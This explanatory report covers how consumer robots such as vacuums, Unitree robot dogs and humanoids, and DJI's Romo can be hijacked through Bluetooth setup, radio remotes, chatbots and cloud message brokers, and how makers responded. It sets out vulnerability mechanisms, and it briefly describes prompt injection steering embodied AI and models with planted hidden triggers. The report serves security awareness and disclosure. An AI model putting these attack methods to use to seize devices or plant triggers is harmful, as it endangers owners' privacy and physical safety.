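# Hijacking of consumer robots through the interfaces used to reprogram them

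## How a consumer robot can be reprogrammed, and by whom

Consumer robots are machines that people buy for the home or garden and that move and act partly on their own. Robot vacuums are the most familiar kind, and others include mowers, window cleaners, desk companions, robot dogs and, more recently, humanoids. Most contain a networked computer, so their behaviour can change after they leave the factory. A reprogramming interface is any channel through which someone can change a robot's commands, settings, instructions, AI model or software after sale. Hijacking means gaining control of a robot's actions without the right to do so.

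The Qrevo Curv 2 Flow, a vacuum and mop from the Chinese company Roborock, is an ordinary example. It has microphones, a speaker, a laser scanner for mapping rooms, a sensor that recognises obstacles, and both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, as Roborock sets out in the user manual. One of its lights pulses blue during "remote viewing". Quite a few people can change what it does:

- The owner starts, stops and schedules it from a phone app, and marks no-go zones on its map.
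- Relatives can do so too, once the owner shares the robot with their accounts, which takes only Roborock's invitation form and a phone number or email address.
- Anyone standing beside it can press its buttons. Those start and stop it, but they also restore factory settings, or reset the Wi-Fi so that someone can begin adding the robot to an app as a new device.
- People in the room can speak to it, if the model has a voice assistant and the owner has left it on.
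- Other software can command it. Volunteers at Home Assistant, a free program for running a smart home, have worked out more than 100 of the commands that Roborock's machines accept, according to Home Assistant's *Roborock* page.
- Roborock writes the software and runs the servers. Even commands that never leave the house depend on those servers, because the vacuum shuts off its local control channel whenever it cannot reach them. (A newer smart-home standard, Matter, avoids this but offers fewer controls.)

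An intruder would be one more name on the list, using one of the same channels.

### Five layers of behaviour

The shallowest change anyone can make to a robot is to give it a single command, such as "start", "return to the dock" or "go to this spot on the map". This changes the robot's goal only for the current job.

Settings and limits last longer than a single command, so changing them affects every later task. They include schedules, no-go zones, speed, the child lock that disables the buttons, and do-not-disturb hours. For example, if someone moves a mower's boundary to include a flower bed, the mower will cut down the flowers when it carries out a legitimate command to mow the lawn.

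Some robots also use a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text that can hold a conversation or turn a spoken request into a plan. Makers and owners steer it with written instructions, which can include a persona such as a patient tutor for a six-year-old. Changing these instructions is the closest thing to changing the robot's goals in the everyday sense, because they state in plain language what the robot should try to do. The model is vulnerable because it receives its instructions and whatever it hears or reads through much the same channel. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text, speech or other input where the model will treat it as an instruction. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes experiments in which text placed in the surroundings steered driving and drone-landing systems without any change to their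 software.

The AI model is the layer beneath the instructions, the trained network that determines how the robot recognises a sock or responds to a sentence. A vacuum with no language model can still have this layer. Roborock describes speech and obstacle recognition that run on the robot in its *Trust Center*, a page on the security of its vacuums. Nobody writes goals into such a model line by line, but retraining or replacing it changes how the robot tends to behave, so that the same request leads to a different action, or the robot no longer treats a sleeping cat as an obstacle. A tampered model may also contain a planted trigger, a hidden phrase that changes its behaviour, and the owner may notice nothing until that phrase appears.

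The system software is the lowest layer. It drives the motors, receives commands, stores settings and runs the model. Firmware is the software that a maker installs on a device and replaces through updates. Root access is unrestricted control of the robot's computer, including the ability to replace its software. Someone with root access to a robot vacuum can turn it from a cleaner into a mobile listening device.

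Control of a lower layer usually brings control of the layers above it, because the lower layer carries out their instructions. For example, a no-go zone is a set of coordinates in the robot's memory. Someone who can rewrite the firmware can change the coordinates, or make the firmware ignore them while the app still shows the owner an intact zone. They can also replace the model or add a sentence to its instructions. An intruder who can only send commands has much less control, because they are limited to what the command list offers.

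Root access to a robot does not let an intruder change everything. If the language model runs on the maker's server, the intruder cannot change the model through the robot, but can still alter what the model receives and what the robot does with its answers. Changing the software also cannot remove a limit built into separate hardware, such as a motor that physically cannot turn above a certain speed.

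Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, found the same dependence when they examined a robot dog from its Bluetooth setup to its firmware. They write that failures in the supporting layers "propagate upward and outward" and can undo the AI's safeguards even when the model behaves as designed. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, divide a humanoid into seven layers, from the mechanical body through sensing and decision-making to the social interface. They base these layers on how the robot is built, whereas the five layers in this report are based on what a person can alter. They also describe faults spreading between layers and criticize most earlier research for examining each layer by itself.

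### From the phone to the robot

When an owner at the office taps "clean" in the app, the app usually cannot reach the vacuum directly, because the home router blocks uninvited connections from outside. The app instead sends the command to a cloud server, run by the maker or a contractor, which passes it down a connection that the robot opened and keeps open. The server is often a message broker, which passes messages between robots, apps and the maker, commonly using a protocol called MQTT. *Sneak into Your Room* (Jia, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes this arrangement. In MQTT, the robot subscribes to a named channel, the app publishes a command there, and the broker delivers it. The maker sets the policy on who may publish and subscribe to which channels.

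That policy matters because the broker serves a fleet, meaning all of one maker's robots that are connected to its servers. Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues (2024) call the servers behind connected devices an easy entry point, from which an attack can spread to any device that connects to them.

A user can control a robot remotely only after the maker's cloud has recorded which person is paired with which robot. *Your IoTs Are (Not) Mine* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2019) calls this pairing remote binding. The user first logs in to the cloud. Since a new robot seldom has a keyboard or screen, the user's phone often sends it the Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robot then joins the home Wi-Fi and identifies itself to the same cloud. The phone and robot find each other locally, the app obtains the robot's ID, and the cloud records the pairing. Resetting the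 robot should erase that record. The cloud tracks whether each robot is online and whether it has a user, and remote control requires both.

Some robots connect by a different route. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes a window cleaner that has only Bluetooth and reaches the cloud through its owner's phone. It also describes a mower with a camera, GPS and its own cellular modem. Securing the household's Wi-Fi does not protect the mower's cellular connection.

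The maker can also change a robot considerably through updates sent from its servers. In 2020, a Roborock update added a live camera view and remote-driving controls to a vacuum already on sale, as Android Central reported in *You can now use the Roborock S6 MaxV's camera as it vacuums*. Makers usually protect updates by signing the firmware, so that the robot installs it only if a cryptographic signature shows that it comes from an approved source. Without that check, anyone who can deliver a file to the updater can install their own software on the robot.

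Some makers also keep remote maintenance access, a connection through which their staff can log in to a customer's robot, for instance to diagnose a fault without a visit. Its safety depends heavily on the login. If every robot of a model has the same password or key, called a shared credential, anyone who buys one robot and extracts the credential can use it to log in to all the others.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

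Authentication means checking who is sending a command, and authorisation means checking whether that sender may give that command to that particular robot. A hotel receptionist does both by looking at a guest's passport and then handing over a card that opens one room until checkout. If the card opened every door, the passport check would still identify the guest, but the hotel would have no control over which rooms the guest could enter.

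A robot can be hijacked if its server checks that the sender of a request has a valid account but not that the sender owns the robot. Chen and colleagues argue that the cloud must authenticate both the user and the device, and must separately confirm ownership before it creates or removes a binding between them. They also warn against treating a robot's ID as proof of anything. Makers print IDs on labels and boxes, where shippers and resellers can read them, and a customer could buy a device, note its ID and return it to the shop.

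Sabouri (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that authentication at one layer of a robot's communications does not automatically extend to the adjacent layer. For example, a robot's app can require a strong password while its Bluetooth channel requires no authentication.

Most owners encounter authorisation through sharing features. A eufy robot vacuum belongs to a single account, whose holder can give relatives access, according to *How to share E25/E28 RoboVac access with my family?*. Yarbo, which makes yard robots, lets an owner invite up to five people. Each must pair with the robot over Bluetooth at least once before operating it, and can do only what the owner has permitted.

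A physical presence check is stricter than that Bluetooth step because it requires someone to touch the robot, for example by pressing a button, before making certain changes. Roborock says that video calls stay off until someone presses a button on the vacuum, and that each call also needs a gesture password, which the robot itself verifies. If this works as described, breaking into an account on the company's servers would not be enough to open the camera.

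### Strangers, owners and staff

An attacker using the Bluetooth channel has to be within radio range, perhaps on the pavement or in the next flat, while an attacker on the internet can be anywhere and may reach many homes at once. *Beware of the App! On the Vulnerability Surface of Smart Devices* (2019), a study of the phone apps for 96 popular devices, likewise notes that Bluetooth-only control tends to confine an attacker to the neighbourhood, while a compromised cloud service is a long-range risk. This difference matters less if a flaw is wormable, meaning that one compromised robot can compromise others without human help, because the attacker may then need to come within range only once.

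The remaining people have, or once had, some right to be there.

Some hobbyists break into their own robots. Giese (2023), a researcher who takes apart connected devices, lists their reasons: the hardware is interesting, and they may want to stop the device from constantly contacting its maker, run their own smart-home software, or check whether the maker's privacy claims are true. A hobbyist may have no interest in anyone else's robot, but will use some of the same techniques as a thief to get root access.

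A careless owner may reuse a password, give a robot instructions without thinking them through, or never open the settings. In the last case, the maker's defaults determine nearly everything. One Samsung vacuum lets users view the home through its front camera by default, and they have to hold down two buttons to turn this off, according to Samsung's *Monitor and manage your Jet Bot in the SmartThings app*. Roborock instead uses a button to turn the camera feature on.

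Other members of the household are harder to classify. A flatmate or a former partner may know the Wi-Fi password and can pick up the robot. Stuart, a Dyson community manager, explains in *How to add a second user to your robot* that a second person can connect with a separate login, after which the app asks whether they are the new owner. Someone who answers "No, I'm just using it" can still view the maps and control the schedule, which is less suitable for a couple who are separating than for a family.

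The previous owner of a second-hand robot may pose a risk if resetting it doesn't remove their access. Researchers described a similar problem with connected devices in hotel rooms in a 2019 message to OASIS, which maintains the MQTT standard. A former guest could still be able to unlock the door after someone else had moved in.

The maker's staff can also have access to the robot, and this can be a selling point. 1X advertises a home humanoid, NEO, and says owners can assign it chores by button or voice. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. The Robot Report describes this expert as a teleoperator, a person steering the robot from elsewhere, and mentions no-go zones that are supposed to keep the robot out of chosen parts of the home. When OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* appeared, 1X had not specified what NEO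 would do unaided at launch, so it was still unclear how much of the work teleoperators would do.

### What a robot adds to the risk

A robot with a camera can drive into the next room, unlike an ordinary security camera, which records only what its owner pointed it at. Ullrich, Classen and colleagues (2019) noted in *Vacuums in the Cloud* that robot vacuums bring sensors into private spaces, send data to the cloud and sit inside the home network, where an intruder may be able to reach other devices.

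Consumer robots can also do harm by moving. Even for its vacuum, Roborock tells owners to keep hair and fingers away from moving parts, put barriers around raised floors, and not run it in a room where an infant is sleeping. Those warnings are written for a robot that works properly and runs when its owner decides.

Larger robots can do more harm when hijacked. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot dog moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules, comparable to a 15-kilogram weight dropped from one and a half metres, and enough to injure someone severely. A five-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second would carry a thousandth of that. Legged robots also have to keep their balance, and Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss its footing on stairs. An attacker could therefore make a legged robot fall by interfering with the signal, without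 gaining control of it.

Each of these interfaces has a legitimate use, so closing them all would shut out people who need them. Owners need the setup channel to connect the robot to Wi-Fi and the cloud route to control it when they are away from home. Updates fix flaws discovered after sale, and a maintenance login can avoid the need to ship a heavy mower back for repair. Hobbyists who want to know what a vacuum sends to its maker need access to its software. The difficulty is that attackers can use the same access. In *Why hack the vacuum cleaner?*, Leder (2022) included a slide about a 2018 vacuum that accepted unsigned firmware, listing "can be modified by user" under "good" and "attacker as well" under "bad".

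## Unitree's robots: wireless setup and control open to anyone nearby

A new robot has to receive a Wi-Fi password before it can connect to the internet, so it cannot check with the maker's cloud whether the phone sending the password belongs to its owner. The maker needs another way to keep strangers out of the setup channel. Unitree, a Chinese company founded in Hangzhou in 2016, twice failed to do this, on robots that can do much more damage than a robot vacuum.

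Unitree makes robot dogs, including the Go2 and the B2, and humanoids, including the G1 and the H1. A G1 costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). These robots are still unusual in homes, but ordinary people can buy them. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that Unitree's humanoids had gone on sale through Amazon by early 2026. Researchers can afford them too. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is why so many of them focus on Unitree. So the number of flaws below is weak evidence that Unitree's robots are less secure than a competitor's, which fewer researchers may have examined.

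### UniPwn: one key for every robot

Andreas Makris, a security researcher, found the flaw in April 2025 and worked out the details with Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov. They named it UniPwn. It affected the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 because these models share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

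A phone gives a Unitree robot its Wi-Fi details over a Bluetooth channel. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes three mistakes in that channel, each of which made the next one worse.

The robot encrypted its Bluetooth messages, but every unit used the same key. To check that a sender was a legitimate user, the robot looked only for one fixed word encrypted with that key, according to Makris and Finisterre. Because the word was the same for everybody, the check couldn't identify who was sending it.

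The robot's handling of the Wi-Fi details was worse. Its software inserted the network name and password into an operating system command and ran that command with root authority, without checking that the text was only a name and a password. Someone could therefore put a system command in the password field and the robot would run it. This is a very old programming mistake called command injection.

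Fixing the login alone would not have been enough, because the flaw was also one of authorisation. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, points out that a proper login would have blocked strangers, but that any legitimate user of the setup channel could still have run commands as root. A relative whom the owner trusts to change the Wi-Fi network could also have replaced the robot's software.

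Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, through LinkedIn, a public GitHub page and an email to more than a dozen addresses, several of them for sales. Unitree suggested a bounty programme, and two weeks later it created an email address for security reports. It refused the researchers' offers to demonstrate the flaw in person or on a robot that Unitree would lend them. In late June an employee wrote that the company just needed more time. On 20 July Unitree acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities, but wrote that fixing them would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". AHA! shortens this to a fix that may take years, which slightly overstates the delay. The researchers heard nothing after 25 July and published on 20 September.

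This account comes only from the researchers and is not quite consistent. In their summary they complain of no meaningful engagement, but their dated record shows Unitree replying, slowly and unhelpfully, for about two months. Publishing also increased the risk to owners. Makris had already posted the shared keys on X in July, and the September release included working attack tools when owners had no update to install.

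On 29 September Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reported that most of the issues had been fixed. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates did not fix the vulnerability. Unitree's statement and AHA!'s finding can both be true, since Unitree had only said the updates were coming soon, but an owner who read the headline could easily have thought the robot was safe.

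It is unclear which version finally fixed UniPwn. INCIBE lists the G1 and H1 as affected up to version 1.4.4, and the Go2 and B2 up to 1.1.8. For the G1 and Go2, those are also the newest versions that AHA! tested, so the limits may only reflect where testing stopped. Posch's *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (2026) shows that the YouTuber Benn Jordan could still use the Wi-Fi password field to run commands on a Unitree robot dog in May 2026. Another critical command-injection flaw in the Go2 followed in October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates its severity 9.4 out of 10 and describes it as not known to be exploited. It affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, all numbered below the 1.1.13 update that Unitree had released in February.

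In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and to disable Bluetooth. The isolated network protects the owner's other devices, but it doesn't stop an attacker who connects over Bluetooth, so disabling Bluetooth is the step that matters for UniPwn. It may also be the harder step. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches said.

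### A remote control that only new hardware can fix

Owners can also steer a G1 with a radio remote that looks like a game controller. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025, showed that strangers can do the same. The three researchers were working with the Chinese security company Darknavy. The details of the remote are in *39C3*, a German news report on the talk by heise.

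The radio link had no encryption and hardly any authentication. The main obstacle was a two-byte value with only 65,536 possibilities, which the researchers found by brute force. In a recorded demonstration, they controlled a G1 without having touched it or knowing its pairing password. Unitree told them it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware.

If that is right, everyone who already owns a G1 with this remote will have the weakness for as long as they keep the robot. The cause is probably the radio module, which a software update cannot replace. Many people could be affected, since the researchers put G1 sales at more than 50,000.

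The radio attack gives an attacker less control than UniPwn. It only lets them send individual commands, and the takeover presumably ends when they go out of range. Even so, a few seconds of steering a 41-kilogram, two-legged robot near a staircase or a small child could cause an injury.

Other attacks described in the same talk did not require the attacker to be nearby. Qu and colleagues say they used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service to take over any G1 connected to the internet, and got the voice assistant to run system commands. According to heise, the remote-access password was often trivial to work out from the robot's serial number. Serial numbers are poor secrets, like the device IDs that Chen and colleagues warned about.

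### UniBLEed: a key for anyone who asked

Olivier Laflamme, who wrote the Go2 write-up mentioned above, spent about three months on the G1 EDU, an edition for people who want to program the robot themselves. On 27 August 2026 he published two separate ways to get root access to it, under the name UniBLEed. One, catalogued as CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth, and the other, CVE-2026-76639, goes through the robot's chatbot.

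By this time, each G1 EDU had its own key instead of one shared by all units, and a phone needed that key before the robot would accept new Wi-Fi settings. The robot sent the key to any Bluetooth device that requested it, without pairing, but encrypted so that only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. The phone app forwarded the encrypted key to a server, which returned the usable key.

The server did not check who owned the robot. It required a valid Unitree account, which is free, and then opened the key of whichever robot the account holder named, so it authenticated users without checking that they were authorised. The design was otherwise sensible for a robot with no internet connection, because the phone has one and the server can look up the robot's owner. Laflamme thought the design safe in theory, according to passages of his write-up quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini,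 2026).

The key gave an intruder access to the Wi-Fi settings and to the channel that sets up live connections to the robot, but it did not by itself give root access. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* describes two programming errors that the attack also needed. The first was similar to the UniPwn mistake. A setup script copied text from the Wi-Fi password into a configuration file without making it harmless, which let an attacker force the robot onto a network that the attacker chose. The second was a buffer overflow. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for the incoming Wi-Fi name but did not check the name's length, so an overlong name spilled into neighbouring memory, where it could change what the program ran next.

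The G1 EDU can also be hijacked through its chatbot, without Bluetooth or the cloud. The chatbot accepts uploaded files as extra knowledge, but the upload service barely checked their names. A specially written name could place a file outside the chatbot's folder, where another program would run it as a script with root access, allowing an attacker to replace the robot's software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes two further weaknesses that made this possible without a login: an open gateway into the robot's internal messaging, and a key stored where any program could read it. According to Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026), the attacker must be on the same network as the robot, connected by cable or through the G1's own Wi-Fi hotspot.

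The chatbot route scores 8.7 on the standard severity scale and the Bluetooth route 7.7, partly because the Bluetooth attack is more complicated to carry out. But Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the chatbot route. Unitree's ranking seems the better guide to the danger for an owner, since a passer-by is much more likely to be in Bluetooth range than on the robot's own network.

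Laflamme's title somewhat overstates the attack by describing it as unauthenticated root access on "any" G1 within Bluetooth range. The robot required no login, but the cloud step required an account, though a free one was enough. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody had confirmed the flaws on any robot other than the EDU.

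### What Unitree has fixed

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. Owners did not have to do anything. A stranger's account could no longer obtain the key to someone else's robot, so the attack stopped working as Laflamme had demonstrated it.

The faults in the robot itself were still there when he published. An owner could still get the key to their own robot, according to The Hacker News, and the unpaired Bluetooth access and the buffer overflow remained. Anyone who had collected a robot's key before July could still use it. A household could therefore still be at risk from someone who has, or once had, the robot on their own account.

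Accounts of the firmware differ mostly because they were written at different times. On 28 August The Hacker News could not verify any fixed version, and the official records list everything up to 1.5.2 as affected. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, cites Laflamme as saying that this version reportedly blocks the chain but that he has not checked it.

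Version 1.5.5.0 is the one to install, but an update that "blocks the chain" could still leave one of the flaws unfixed. The Bluetooth attack required knowing where the vulnerable program sat in the robot's memory, and Laflamme used the chatbot flaw to find out. An update that fixed only the chatbot's file handling would stop the demonstrated Bluetooth attack but leave the overflow open to anyone with another way to locate the program. Similarly, an update to the Bluetooth software might leave the chatbot route open. Someone would have to test the new version against both flaws to know whether it fixes them.

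The reported bounty totals also differ. Laflamme's timeline, as Paganini quotes it, records $5,000 paid on 6 August, while Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700 in December. Another payment between those dates would explain the difference, but neither article mentions one.

AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* reports that outsiders can get the key material protecting Unitree's firmware files, so they could alter an update and it would still pass the check the robot makes before installing it. This appears to affect all of Unitree's current robots, but when AHA! published the advisory, there was no publicly documented way to put such a file on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

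### What an intruder can do with root access

Both UniBLEed routes end on the computer that controls the G1's movement. With root access there, Laflamme writes, an intruder could:

- watch and listen through the robot's camera and microphones, or speak through its speaker
- replace the AI models that run on the robot, or plant a backdoor in them
- change how the robot perceives its surroundings and how it moves
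- turn off collision detection and other safety checks
- walk the robot out of the building and steal it

Laflamme demonstrated the root access, and the list is what he thinks it makes possible. His view is reasonable, since each item involves software that the computer runs or a device that it controls. Replacing a model and disabling collision detection deserve the most concern. An owner might notice a voice from the speaker, but a robot without collision detection looks normal until something gets in its way, and a model with a planted trigger could be even harder to spot.

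The published UniPwn demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead hide a program in the startup routine to send data out and secretly block firmware updates. That would undermine most of the advice in the previous section, because trying to update a robot after a break-in may have no effect. Makris was particularly worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. Makris said they had ignored attempts to warn them.

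### Can one robot infect the next?

The researchers describe both UniPwn and UniBLEed as wormable. With UniPwn, Makris and Finisterre write, an infected robot can scan for others in Bluetooth range and "automatically compromise them", building a network of hijacked machines. Their reasoning is sound, because an intruder in full control of a robot's computer can use its Bluetooth radio to send the same messages a phone sends, and every target accepted the same key. But the researchers describe no experiment in which one robot infected another, and the tools they released ran on a computer and an Android phone.

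In an experiment with two G1 robots in one room, Laflamme showed that a hijacked G1 can pass the attack on to another. Two robots are too few to show how far the attack would spread, so the experiment does not support later accounts, such as the one in the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits, that it would spread to the next G1 in range "and so on indefinitely". *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, similarly concludes that the risk from the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's shared firmware is publicly documented, but that nobody has independently replicated it at scale across firmware versions.

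A worm keeps spreading only if each infected robot infects, on average, more than one other before somebody cleans it. That depends on how close together the robots are, how owners have set them up and whether they install updates, as TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes. Bluetooth usually reaches some tens of metres, so a chain reaction is a real problem for a university laboratory or a warehouse with thirty humanoids, but little risk to a family with the only one in the street. Unlike an infected computer, an infected robot can also walk to new targets. AHA! imagines an attacker taking over one robot and walking it towards others until they come within range.

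The two flaws also differ in how easily the maker could stop an outbreak. UniBLEed needed Unitree's server to open each new victim's key, so Unitree could block it at the server, and the July ownership check largely did. To spread today, a hijacked G1 would need an account tied to the next robot or a previously stolen key for that robot. UniPwn needed no server, so only new firmware on each robot could stop it. That makes UniPwn more worrying as a worm, even though only UniBLEed has experimental support.

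There is no sign of a real outbreak of either. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that the UniBLEed Bluetooth flaw is not on the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

### How Unitree treated the people who reported flaws

Before UniPwn, Makris and Finisterre had exposed a remote-access backdoor in an older robot dog, the Go1. Axios covered it in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). They say that Unitree had ignored reports for years. Laflamme had a very different experience with Unitree, beginning only a month after UniPwn was published. He and a colleague reported two flaws in the Go2 that autumn. Both let them run their own code as root through features for programming the robot's actions, and one involved altering the ready-made action blocks that the phone app stores.

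| | First report to publication | Unitree's response | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | May to September 2025 | Replies for about two months, then silence | None available at publication |
| Two Go2 flaws | October 2025 to February 2026 | Reply within a day; reproduced both flaws in under three weeks | Update 1.1.13 released days before publication; one flaw likely to stay in the EDU edition |
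| UniBLEed | May to August 2026 | Cooperation that Laflamme calls close to ideal; bounty paid | Cloud fixed before publication; firmware five days after it |

The waits were similar, at three to four months each, but Unitree's response changed. On 19 November 2025 it opened a Security Response Center with a formal process for reporting flaws, and Laflamme thought the company was "clearly working to rebuild trust" after UniPwn. heise reports that Unitree had started building a dedicated security team only that year.

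There are reasons not to make too much of the contrast. Unitree paid Laflamme for the UniBLEed reports, so his praise comes from someone who benefited from the new system, though that doesn't make it false. The UniBLEed cloud fix was also easier than the UniPwn repair, because an ownership check on one server takes effect everywhere at once, whereas the UniPwn repair had to reach every robot. The Go2 case also involved a leak. In November 2025, someone at a Chinese security lab posted on X a link to the confidential report, which Laflamme had given only to Unitree. Laflamme believed the post was an honest mistake, but the lab should never have had the link. Even while praising Unitree's security staff, he described them as stretched extremely thin.

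Still, Unitree seems to have improved. In July 2025 it told researchers to expect to wait quarters or years, but a year later it fixed the most dangerous part of a new flaw before the flaw became public.

Some flaws would remain even if Unitree were more cooperative. Fixing the radio remote requires new hardware. Laflamme expects the Go2 flaw to remain in the EDU edition, whose buyers want to send the robot their own commands. The robot's internal messaging system accepts commands without authentication, and Unitree's security team indicated that this would probably not change because of "the nature and requirements of that offering".

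## DJI Romo, Shark and Eiliko: cloud servers that did not check ownership

An attacker has to be near a Unitree robot to take it over by Bluetooth or radio. A fault in a maker's cloud can let an attacker reach robots from anywhere, because the cloud has an open connection to all of the maker's robots. In 2026 researchers found serious cloud faults at three companies: DJI, a Chinese drone maker that had recently started selling robot vacuums; SharkNinja, the Massachusetts company that makes Shark vacuums; and Energize Lab, which makes small companion robots.

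### A game controller and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, thought it would be fun to drive his DJI Romo with a PlayStation 5 controller, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). The Romo is DJI's first robot vacuum and costs around $2,000. DJI's phone app already offered remote control, but to use the controller he needed his own program that could communicate with DJI's servers as the app does. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how.

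When he connected the program, about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the credentials for his own vacuum also gave him live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data from the others. Their internet addresses showed roughly where they were. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reports that his program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. He could pick out one vacuum by its serial number, see that it was cleaning with 80% of its battery left, and produce an accurate floor plan of the home.

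Azdoufal could watch Romo vacuums map each room as they worked, so their live messages evidently contained enough data to redraw the map. This exposed the floor plans, even though DroneXL had praised the Romo at its European launch for storing room maps on the vacuum instead of in the cloud.

The evidence that Azdoufal could read the robots' data is stronger than the evidence that he could control them. On 10 February, Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, watched a live demonstration in which thousands of robots sent in data. The Verge reports that Azdoufal could not drive its own Romo that day, or see and hear through it, because DJI had already restricted that access after both men contacted the company. Azdoufal says he had tested the driving and the camera earlier with a friend. Hollister could not check this claim, but it is probably true, because DJI would have had little need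 to block access that did not exist.

The reported number of devices ranges from 6,700 to more than 10,000, mainly because sources counted different things. TechSpot gives roughly 6,700 Romos, which most outlets rounded up to 7,000. The total exceeds 10,000 when it includes several thousand of DJI's portable power stations, which are large backup batteries that used the same servers. A post on X that Popular Science reproduces refers to "over 10 000 robots", which seems to count the batteries as robots.

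### Why a genuine credential opened every robot

DJI gives each customer's app a token, a piece of data that proves to the servers that the customer may use their robot. Azdoufal extracted the token for his own Romo, and his program sent it to DJI's message broker, which correctly accepted it because it was genuine.

The program then requested messages from DJI's broker, which used MQTT. An MQTT client can request many robots' channels in a single request. A secure broker checks each request against a list of which accounts may use which channels, and that list should have limited Azdoufal's account to one vacuum. According to DroneXL, DJI's broker had no such access controls, so any logged-in customer could read the traffic of every device.

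The broker should make a similar check on commands and refuse any sent by someone who does not own the target robot. If it lets one through, the robot is unlikely to catch the mistake, because the command arrives over the same trusted connection as the owner's commands.

DJI responded that its devices had always used TLS encryption, the technology behind the padlock in a web browser. DroneXL calls this "true and beside the point". TLS protects a message between two computers, so it would have stopped a neighbour from reading the Romo's traffic off the Wi-Fi. But the protection ends at the broker, which has to decrypt each message to read its address. The broker then encrypts the message again for whoever asked for it, including Azdoufal.

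The location of the servers did not protect the data either. DJI says it stores data on servers in the United States, TechSpot reports, but Azdoufal reached it from Spain. The country where data is stored may determine which government can demand it, but does not limit which customers can log in and read it.

### What DJI fixed, and when

DJI told Popular Science that it had found the vulnerability "through internal review in late January" and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners. That may be accurate, but DJI announced the fix too early. Its spokesperson, Daisy Kong, told The Verge that the problem was fixed, and shortly afterward Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting in, including the one The Verge was reviewing.

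The first update had not reached all of DJI's service nodes, the separate servers that share the work. A program that connected to a node without the new rule could still see everything.

Two other flaws remained open on 17 February. One allowed the Romo's camera to be viewed without entering its PIN. DroneXL writes that owners could do this on their own vacuums, while TechSpot writes that Azdoufal could do it on any device. If DroneXL is right, the people most at risk after the broker fix were those who share an account with someone they don't trust. The other flaw was serious enough that The Verge agreed not to describe it until DJI had a fix.

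DJI had patched the PIN flaw by late February and promised a broader system upgrade within a month, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him*. It also paid Azdoufal $30,000. He showed The Verge the email about the payment, and DJI confirmed that it had rewarded an unnamed researcher for a single discovery. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that DJI did not make clear which discovery it had paid for. The payment therefore doesn't show who found the broker flaw first, since it may have been for one of the other two flaws.

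DJI treated an earlier researcher more harshly than Azdoufal. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, later one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found that DJI had left private keys in public code. DJI also offered him $30,000, but it asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement that four lawyers called extremely risky, and it made a thinly veiled threat under American computer-crime law. He turned the money down.

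### A well-meaning customer as an intruder

"I didn't infringe any rules, I didn't bypass, I didn't crack," Azdoufal told The Verge. This is a fair description of how he got in. He discovered the problem by accident, then deliberately collected 100,000 messages and drew a stranger's floor plan to find out how bad it was, and reported it. Most headlines wrongly called the whole episode an accident.

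His original project was harmless. He only wanted to control his own robot vacuum, which its maker already let him do from a phone. The danger came from the server, which did not check who owned each robot.

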